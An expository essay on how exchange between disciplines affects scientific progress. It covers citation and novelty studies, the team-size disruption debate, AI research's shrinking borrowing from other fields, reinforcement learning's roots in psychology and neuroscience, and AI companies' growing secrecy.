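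An invented example shows how steady work in several fields can lead to a sudden jump in performance. A new laboratory instrument needs a lens, a dye and a computer program, each from a different field. It can process 100 samples an hour, but only when all three parts are good enough. Until then, laboratories use the old design, which starts at 50 samples an hour and improves by one sample an hour each year. The table gives each part's quality as a share of what the new instrument needs.

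| Year | Lens | Dye | Program | Fastest instrument (samples an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 50 |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 40% | 55 |
| 10 | ready | ready | 70% | 60 |
| 14 | ready | ready | 94% | 64 |
| 15 | ready | ready | ready | 100 |

The trend predicted 65 samples an hour in year 15, so the new instrument is a jump of 35 years, although no part improved suddenly. Better exchange between disciplines would mainly change the date when the instrument first worked. If mathematicians had written a suitable program for another purpose in year 8, and somebody had noticed, the instrument would have worked in year 10 and the jump would have been slightly larger, at 40 years. If each part had improved the old instrument on its own, the same work would have produced three smaller steps.

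### What crossing costs

The first difficulty with working across disciplines is the time it takes to learn them. Jones studied 2.9 million American patents from 1963 to 1999 and found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period. Inventors who worked alone became about 6 per cent less likely to switch fields with each decade.

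Jones argues that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, so people specialise more narrowly and need partners. As his argument predicts, patents that built, directly or indirectly, on more earlier patents also had larger teams. He found ages for only some of the inventors, who were not a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialisation also appear in that smaller group. If he is right, exchange between fields becomes more necessary as knowledge grows, but also harder, because fewer people know two fields well enough to connect them.

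Partners then have to coordinate, and *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* lists some of the practical obstacles. People from distant disciplines tend to work in different buildings, go to different conferences, publish in different journals and use different scientific languages. The number of working relationships also grows faster than the team, from three pairs among three people to 45 among ten.

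Referees can be another obstacle. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), software-engineering researchers who worked across disciplines reported that referees often called their papers out of scope or lacked the expertise to judge them. They advised making the team member from the journal's field the lead author, and a few suggested becoming established before trying such work. Scientists have long presented unfamiliar ideas in familiar forms. Uzzi and colleagues note in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013) that Newton used accepted geometry to present his laws of gravitation, although his new calculus had been important in working them out.

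Xiang and colleagues measured how changing fields affects people at the start of a career, using all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from that of their last degree. After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, an applicant who made an average-sized change of field was 5.3 per cent less likely to get in, which lowers a 15 per cent chance by only 0.8 percentage points.

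The effect after admission was larger. Students who had made an average-sized change of field were 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time, and they did not gain publications or citations. They were also no more likely to have an outstanding early record, so the data do not support the idea that changing fields is risky but improves the chance of exceptional success. But the study covers only the early publications of people who moved, so it cannot show how much their new colleagues learned from them.

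### Unusual combinations and citations

Uzzi and colleagues measured how unusual a paper's sources are across 17.9 million papers from all fields. They took every pair of works that a paper cites, noted the two journals, and counted how often that pair of journals occurred in the year's papers. Then they compared this count with randomly rewired citation networks, in which each paper kept the same number of citations:

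$$z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{expected count}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If chance would produce about 100 pairings, with a standard deviation of 10, and only 60 occur, $z$ is −4 and the pair counts as unusual. A paper's median $z$ shows how conventional its sources are overall, and its tenth percentile shows whether it includes some unusual pairs. The table gives the share of papers from the 1990s that became "hits", meaning they ranked in the top 5 per cent by citations after eight years.

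| Sources overall | With some unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Less conventional | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The most successful papers drew mostly on conventional combinations of sources, with a few unusual pairs added. Only 6.7 per cent of papers did this. Papers with unusual pairs but less conventional sources overall had a success rate barely above the average of 5 per cent. Teams of three or more were 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to include unusual pairs, and their sources were just as conventional overall.

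Only 40.1 per cent of journal pairs from different disciplines were rarer than chance would predict, so interdisciplinary pairs are often not unusual. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* explains that some mixtures have become routine, such as the physics, chemistry and engineering that make up materials science. Even if Uzzi and colleagues are right about unusual pairs, a grant for any project that combines two disciplines would often pay for a familiar combination.

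Shi and Evans used a stricter definition of novelty. Each year, they trained a model to predict which combinations of keywords would appear in the next year's papers, and they called a paper surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability. They did the same separately for combinations of cited journals. Their data covered 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Biomedical papers that were most surprising on both measures were about five times as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10 per cent by citations.

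They also examined who wrote the surprising papers. Biomedical papers whose authors had published furthest from the journal's field were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. This distance predicted success better than the team's mix of disciplines or the variety of an author's career. This suggests that presenting a solution to an audience in a distant field may matter more than bringing several disciplines together in one team.

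However, published papers may give too favourable a picture of outsiders' work, because referees have already rejected many others. Suppose outsiders start 100 projects, publish 20 and have seven hits, while insiders start 100, publish 80 and have eight hits. The outsiders' hit rate among published papers is 35 per cent, 3.5 times the insiders' 10 per cent, even though the outsiders had fewer hits per project.

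The results for patents fit this explanation. The most surprising patents were only twice as likely to be hits as a random patent, and unusual mixtures of fields were less predictive. Shi and Evans point out that patent examiners, unlike referees, do not enforce disciplinary boundaries. In science, papers by outsiders may do well because only the best get past the referees, or because the boundaries have left more good combinations for outsiders to find. The citation data can't separate these two possibilities.

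Other studies find that recognition comes late or not at all. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes earlier work in which novel papers appeared in less prominent journals and were less likely to be highly cited in the short term. It also notes that later researchers supported Uzzi's method with other data, though none repeated the study exactly. Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers had surprising contents but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper. They attribute this to prize committees that belong to a discipline and undervalue work from outside it.

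Findings on the citation impact of interdisciplinary work conflict. According to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), a study of 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers found that 69.9 per cent of the pairs of disciplines they cited were associated with higher citation impact. But an earlier study of Dutch physicists found that programmes publishing more outside physics had less impact. The gap was smaller with measures that adjust for differences in citation habits, so those differences explain part of it.

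Articles that are new in more ways don't reliably receive more citations. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to classify 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications*. Articles that were new only in their results received more citations than those that also had new theory and new methods. All the articles had passed review at the same selective journal, and the model may have misclassified some, so the result is weak evidence about science in general.

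### Large and small teams

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) concluded from data on more than 50 million teams that large teams mainly refine existing ideas. If they are right, the big collaborations that link many specialties might make progress smoother without producing many breakthroughs. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2019, and its finding became one of the best known in the study of science. In October 2026, two groups disagreed about whether the finding is true.

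The study used a disruption index. It treats a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the older work it drew on:

$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

$N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite only the references. Suppose these are 60, 20 and 20, so $D$ is 0.4. If the paper had a much longer reference list, 30 of the 60 might also cite something on it, as might 920 more papers that don't cite the paper itself. $D$ would then fall to −0.02, although the discovery would be the same.

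Larger teams cite more references. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers and reproduced the earlier finding that small teams score higher on the disruption index $D$. When they deleted references at random until teams of every size had similar numbers of them, larger teams scored higher. They also proposed a new index, which calculates $D$ against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It also ranks Nobel-winning papers above ordinary ones 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for $D$.

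Wu and two colleagues replied within weeks. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, examined a 1995 paper that extended another group's Nobel-winning discovery from rubidium to sodium. The old index gives it −0.55, which fits an extension of earlier work, while the new one gives it +0.61. The reason is arithmetical. If $N$ later papers cite a paper, $a$ of them also cite a given reference, and $b$ others cite only the reference, the score against that reference is

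$$d = \frac{N - 2a}{N + b}$$

A paper with 1,000 citations therefore can't score below zero against any reference with fewer than 500. If a reference has 50 citations, all from papers that also cite the first paper, the score is still 0.9. Famous papers tend to score high for this reason alone, which may partly explain why the new index identifies prizewinners so well. Papers by larger teams also tend to receive more citations, so the same bias could produce some of the index's rise with team size.

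Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists, using 9.4 million articles. Papers by larger teams were still more likely to be among the 5 per cent that most strongly developed earlier work, but this does not show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers. Huang and Xie cite an earlier analysis in which the small-team advantage largely disappeared after allowing for references and citations. The finding of a small-team advantage now looks too uncertain to support a forecast, and so does the opposite claim. Team size is also a poor measure of exchange between disciplines, since ten authors may all be physicists.

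### From citations to the pace of progress

These studies mostly compare papers with one another, and such comparisons can't show how fast a whole field is moving. Hits are defined as the top 5 per cent of papers, so their share would stay the same even if every scientist began to combine ideas from distant fields and discoveries came twice as fast.

The cause of the extra citations is also unclear. A strong laboratory may be able to take on unusual projects and would have written highly cited papers anyway. Huang and Xie state that they have not estimated the effect of adding an author. Case studies have the same problem. AlphaFold 2's team mixed disciplines, but its members also had unusually stable jobs and great skill in machine learning.

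Studying an outside shock to collaboration can bring researchers closer to identifying its effects. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* compares American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those who had not, around the time the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, investigated such links. The work of the scientists with Chinese collaborators lost impact, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had got worse or other scientists had become reluctant to cite it. The shock also affected collaboration between countries rather than disciplines, so it is only indirect evidence about work across disciplines.

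Grants could provide a better test if they could persuade scientists to cross into other fields. But Xiang and colleagues cite research in which scientists mostly avoided large changes of topic even when offered substantial grants. A funder could instead collect proposals from pairs of scientists in different fields, choose among the good ones by lottery, and see whether the winners solved a well-defined problem sooner than the losers. This trial would measure speed directly, but only on problems with an agreed solution.

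### AI tools and the range of topics

AI tools could make it easier to work across disciplines by helping scientists use methods they haven't trained in, but they could also draw everyone towards the same questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics, because work with AI moved towards the areas richest in data. Protein structure, which has a large public archive, is one such area.

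The career figures don't prove that AI caused the success, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, because the users' work was concentrated where data was plentiful, whether or not they would have succeeded without AI.

Individual papers could become more novel even while science as a whole narrows. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a paper's novelty, by its unusual combinations of existing knowledge or by the new terms and concepts it introduces. Neither measures how many topics scientists cover as a group. If 60 of 100 scientists leave their own topics for five topics with large datasets, each may bring a method that nobody has used there. Their papers would then count as unusual combinations, even though most of the old topics had lost people.

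Tools that suggest research ideas may add to the narrowing. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* describes a system that works from pairs of concepts, each of which must occur at least nine times in the literature. Its developers acknowledge that this favours topics scientists already write about and can miss ones that are only starting to appear. They add that some opportunities need more than two concepts. A system that looks only at pairs might suggest combining a lens with a dye, or a dye with a program, but miss an instrument that needs all three.

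## What AI research takes from other disciplines and what it withholds

Almost every science now uses AI tools, but researchers in at least one large branch of AI give a shrinking share of their citations to other sciences. Leading AI companies have also stopped publishing many of their methods, which limits what rival groups and other disciplines can learn.

### Whom language researchers cite

In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) identified which fields cite, and are cited by, about 77,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 82 per cent of the citations in NLP papers went to computer science, 7.6 per cent to linguistics, 2.8 per cent to mathematics and 2.6 per cent to psychology. In 1990, only 54 per cent went to computer science.

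They measured the spread with an index:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \sum_f p_f^2$$

Here $p_f$ is the share of citations that go to field $f$. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random belong to different fields. It is 0.62 if three fields receive 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the citations, and 0.34 if they receive 80, 10 and 10 per cent.

The main reported result is that the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the detailed results give 0.31 for citations that NLP papers received from others. For the citations they gave, the index fell by 0.18, or about 30 per cent, between 1980 and 2020, while the average for 23 fields rose by 0.08. The exact levels are doubtful, because the index can't exceed 0.33 if 82 per cent of citations go to one field, yet Wahle and colleagues give 0.57 for all outgoing citations. The direction of change is more reliable, because computer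 science's growing share of citations also implies a fall.

AI researchers once drew more on neighbouring disciplines. According to *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (2009), a quarter of the citations to the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1988 came from AI journals, more than from any other group, and *Cognitive Science* cited them less in return.

### Isolation or growth

As a field grows, its researchers can give it a larger share of their citations without losing interest in other fields. Suppose 1,000 papers are relevant to a typical NLP project, 100 from NLP and 900 from elsewhere. Some years later, there are 1,000 from NLP and 1,800 from elsewhere. Someone who picks references at random from the relevant papers would now take 36 per cent from NLP, up from 10 per cent.

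In 1980, 5 per cent of the citations in NLP papers were to other NLP papers. That share rose to 20 per cent in 2000 and 40 per cent in 2020, and it did not reach the average for all fields until 2022. Wahle and colleagues accept that the field's growth may have driven part of the trend, but note that other growing fields did not change in the same way.

Borrowed ideas also drop out of reference lists once a field has absorbed them. Few image-recognition papers still cite the recordings from cats' brains that inspired convolutional networks. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) found that the average age of the works AI papers cite fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022, and attributes this to the speed at which new work appears. The study did not measure which disciplines the cited works came from, but much of what AI borrowed is decades old, so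 a shift to recent references would hide it.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the size of each community by comparing the links between 32,559 papers from language, machine-learning and vision conferences with what random choice would produce. In 2022–2024, each community linked to its own work 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Those links depend partly on how similar the papers' texts are; for actual citations, the ratio was 2.0 to 2.3. If a community wrote 40 per cent of the papers, a ratio of 2 would mean that 80 per cent of its citations went to its own work. But the comparison treats every paper as equally relevant to everyone, so ordinary specialisation looks like isolation. It also covers only branches of AI, so it can't show how much they take from other disciplines.

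Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found no general retreat from other disciplines. Across 106,622 AI conference papers from 2000 to 2024, the range of disciplines hardly changed, both in the works the papers cited and in the works that cited them. Self-citation, adjusted for size, fell in most subfields but rose in vision from 4.1 to 6.2 times the chance level. Some of the subject labels look wrong, however, because they show computational mechanics dominating the citations in research on web search.

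NLP research is also moving beyond NLP conferences. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed new authors who wrote at least three NLP papers as first author. The share who published mostly at general machine-learning conferences rose from 5 per cent in 2019 to 21 per cent in 2024. Wahle's sample came from an archive of NLP conferences and journals, so it misses a growing part of the field. It also averages over very different kinds of work. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) covers 2,031 papers that combine NLP with social science. About 41 per cent of their in-text references, or ten per paper, were to work outside computer science and linguistics.

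Growth and faster turnover probably explain much of the decline, but they less easily explain one of Wahle's results. Before 2000, the most cited NLP papers drew on a wider range of fields than other NLP papers did, but after 2010 they drew on a narrower one. NLP researchers therefore seem to have changed which work they reward.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

If AI no longer needed other disciplines, less exchange with them would matter little. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, some speech researchers programmed in what they knew about words, sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that used much more computation did better.

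Sutton thought researchers kept making the mistake of building in knowledge because it helps at first. As computation gets cheaper, that knowledge keeps the program from making good use of the extra compute. He recommended search and learning, which keep improving with more compute. The transformer fits his argument well, since its advantage over older networks grows with compute.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a few days later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks did not learn everything from data, because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. He also thought that general methods often shift human effort to other work, such as designing the network or preparing the data. AlphaFold 2 supports his view, because its designers built in facts about chemical bonds and trained it on structures that biologists had spent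 decades collecting.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes AI research as advancing mainly through experiments and benchmark scores, often without researchers knowing why a method works. Disciplines that offer explanations therefore have less to contribute than those that offer data or faster chips, though that may change if experiments stop producing gains.

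### The case for brain science

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind with a doctorate in neuroscience, made the opposite case with three colleagues in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They argued that studying the brain can suggest new algorithms and show that existing ones are worth pursuing, because a method that the brain turns out to use is more likely to be a useful part of general AI.

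One of their examples was experience replay, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again later. They compared it to the replay of recent experience in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. But Long-Ji Lin described the technique for AI in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats, so this example supports the second benefit better than the first.

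In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) went further and called for a large research programme. They argued that general AI needs abilities that all animals share, such as moving through an unpredictable world and adapting quickly to new situations. Their proposed goal is an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave just like the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They expected the later step from animal to human intelligence to be considerably smaller.

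They also claimed that AI and neuroscience exchange ideas far less than they used to, and that AI still relies on decades-old findings. As a remedy, they wanted to train researchers in both fields.

Progress since 2022 has supported Sutton's view more than that of Zador and colleagues. They wrote that language models struggled with basic causal reasoning and common sense about the physical world, and that a growing number of researchers doubted scaling up would be enough. Language models have since become much better at mathematics and programming through more compute and reinforcement learning, without any new discovery about the brain. But those gains are little evidence about whether AI could build a dam, the kind of ability Zador and colleagues consider fundamental.

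### Reinforcement learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning is a good test of both positions, because its history involves psychology, AI and neuroscience in turn. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats to expect an electric shock after a noise. He then played the noise together with a light before each shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the light, because the noise already led them to expect the shock.

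In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this with a simple rule:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in what the animal expects from one signal, $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, $\lambda$ is the strength of what actually happens, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the strength that all the signals together predicted. If the noise already predicts the shock fully, the bracket is zero and what the animal expects from the light doesn't change.

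Sutton, whose first degree was in psychology, worked with the computer scientist Andrew Barto to extend this idea to events that unfold over time. In their method, temporal-difference learning, a program compares each prediction with the next one and doesn't wait for the final result. The error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $V_{\text{old}}$ is the future reward predicted a moment ago, $V_{\text{new}}$ is the future reward predicted now, and $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a tone always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and $\gamma$ is 1.

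| Moment | Error before training | Error after training | Error after training if no juice comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Time of the juice | +1 | 0 | −1 |

In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of monkeys' dopamine-releasing brain cells. At first the cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys had been trained with a signal that predicted the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead, and their activity dropped when expected juice failed to arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this pattern as a temporal-difference error. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 with a version of Kamin's experiment. When they artificially activated rats' dopamine cells as an expected reward arrived, the rats did learn about the second signal.

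This account is still incomplete. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported dopamine signals in mice that fitted a search backwards from a reward to its likely causes better than they fitted this account. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found that some dopamine signals in mice reflect how unexpected an action is, regardless of reward.

The order of events favours a limited version of the NeuroAI argument. Zador and colleagues write that studies of both animal behaviour and neural activity inspired reinforcement learning. The behavioural studies clearly did, but the dopamine evidence came after the algorithm. The neural evidence also came second for a later method, which predicts the whole range of possible rewards instead of their average. AI researchers published it in 2017, and a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported signs of it in mouse dopamine cells in 2020. In both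 cases, neuroscientists gained a theory from AI, and the neural evidence mainly reassured AI researchers about a method they already had.

This history is consistent with Sutton's view. He objected to building in what people know about a subject, such as chess openings. He took from psychology a general learning rule, whose results improve with more experience and compute. His essay is therefore a poor argument against reading psychology, though it can help researchers choose which parts to borrow.

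### Brain-inspired methods now

The more recent case for NeuroAI focuses on what today's models lack. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, and that further training tends to damage what it learned earlier. People form new memories every day with little harm to older ones.

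Another argument concerns energy. Zador and colleagues estimate that the brain uses about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. They say that training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 300 times as much. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because one trained model can serve millions of people and the brain's figure leaves out the evolution that produced much of its design.

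The workshop's own list of weaknesses includes too few success stories, a lack of theory, and indifference among most AI researchers. Academics in the field also can't match companies' resources, which makes the shortage of successes hard to interpret, because some good ideas work only with a lot of compute.

A result from 2025 shows how hard it is to credit an AI system's performance to ideas from the brain. Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million parameters whose fast and slow parts were loosely modelled on brain regions that work at different speeds. It solved about 40 per cent of a public set of puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation then found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well in its place, and that most of the benefit came from letting the network refine its answer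 repeatedly. A few months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung dropped the biological justification, used a single network with 7 million parameters and reached about 45 per cent.

Exchange in the other direction is growing, but it remains confined to particular groups. In *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) found AI terms in only 3 per cent of about 856,000 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2019, though the yearly share had reached about 10 per cent by the end of that period. Much of this work came from people who had moved from technical disciplines and formed an increasingly separate community. In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) found that the two fields were still developing together, especially in research on neurodegenerative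 disease, but that methods developed in one part of neuroscience rarely spread to another. This supports Zador's complaint that too few people know both fields well.

### What companies have stopped publishing

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's size, design and main sources of training text. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld details of the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. Google published the design of its PaLM model in 2022 but withheld the size of PaLM 2 a year later. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months.

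A group led by researchers at Stanford scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although changes to the questions and the companies covered may explain part of the drop.

Secrecy also affects the disciplines that AI borrows from. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without its code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Biologists had supplied the public data the program depended on, and many wanted to check and extend the program. By the time DeepMind released the code for academic use in November, other groups had built similar programs from the published description.

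### How far open models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, but its developer may still keep the training data and methods secret. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag on its Capabilities Index at about three months. The two estimates are based on different measures, so they don't show that the gap shrank by nine months.

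Open-weight models can keep up with closed ones partly because their developers can train them on the closed models' answers. But a good benchmark score may overstate how well a model does on other tasks.

These comparisons also leave out closed models that nobody outside the company has seen. If a company finishes a model six months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after the release, the open model is nine months behind.

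### How secrecy can make progress look sudden

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. The public got access to ChatGPT in November and GPT-4 in March 2023, so two stages of progress seemed to happen within four months.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A company usually releases models three months after finishing them. After month 6 it releases nothing for a year, then releases its newest model without the usual delay. Its internal progress stays at one point a month in one case and rises to three points a month after month 6 in the other.

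| Month | Best internal model, steady pace | Best internal model, faster pace | Best public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 6 | 106 | 106 | 103 |
| 12 | 112 | 124 | 103 |
| 18 | 118 | 142 | 118 or 142 |

The public trend predicted 115 points for month 18. If internal progress was steady, outsiders see a gain of 15 points in one day, but the new model is only three months ahead of the trend. If progress sped up, the model is 27 months ahead, and outsiders may conclude that the company has made a breakthrough, although staff would have seen the rate change a year earlier. In this example, secrecy alone creates only a small discontinuity, but it can make an acceleration look like a large discontinuity to outsiders.

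Companies have serious reasons for withholding methods. Research is expensive, and a competitor who can read the results saves much of the cost. A published method may also help people misuse AI. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that sharing research and code would probably speed up AI development and make the race between developers closer, which would leave the leader less time to pause for safety.

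Critics reply that companies can use safety as an excuse for protecting profits, and that outsiders can't check claims about models they can't study. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research warned that a company using its best models internally could gain a great deal of power before governments noticed.

The reasons for keeping a method secret apply less strongly to a model's capabilities. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who disagree about much of AI policy, jointly proposed that companies disclose important new capabilities, including those found in unreleased models. A company could do this without revealing its methods, though competitors would still learn that the result is possible, as Baker's group did from AlphaFold 2's contest scores.
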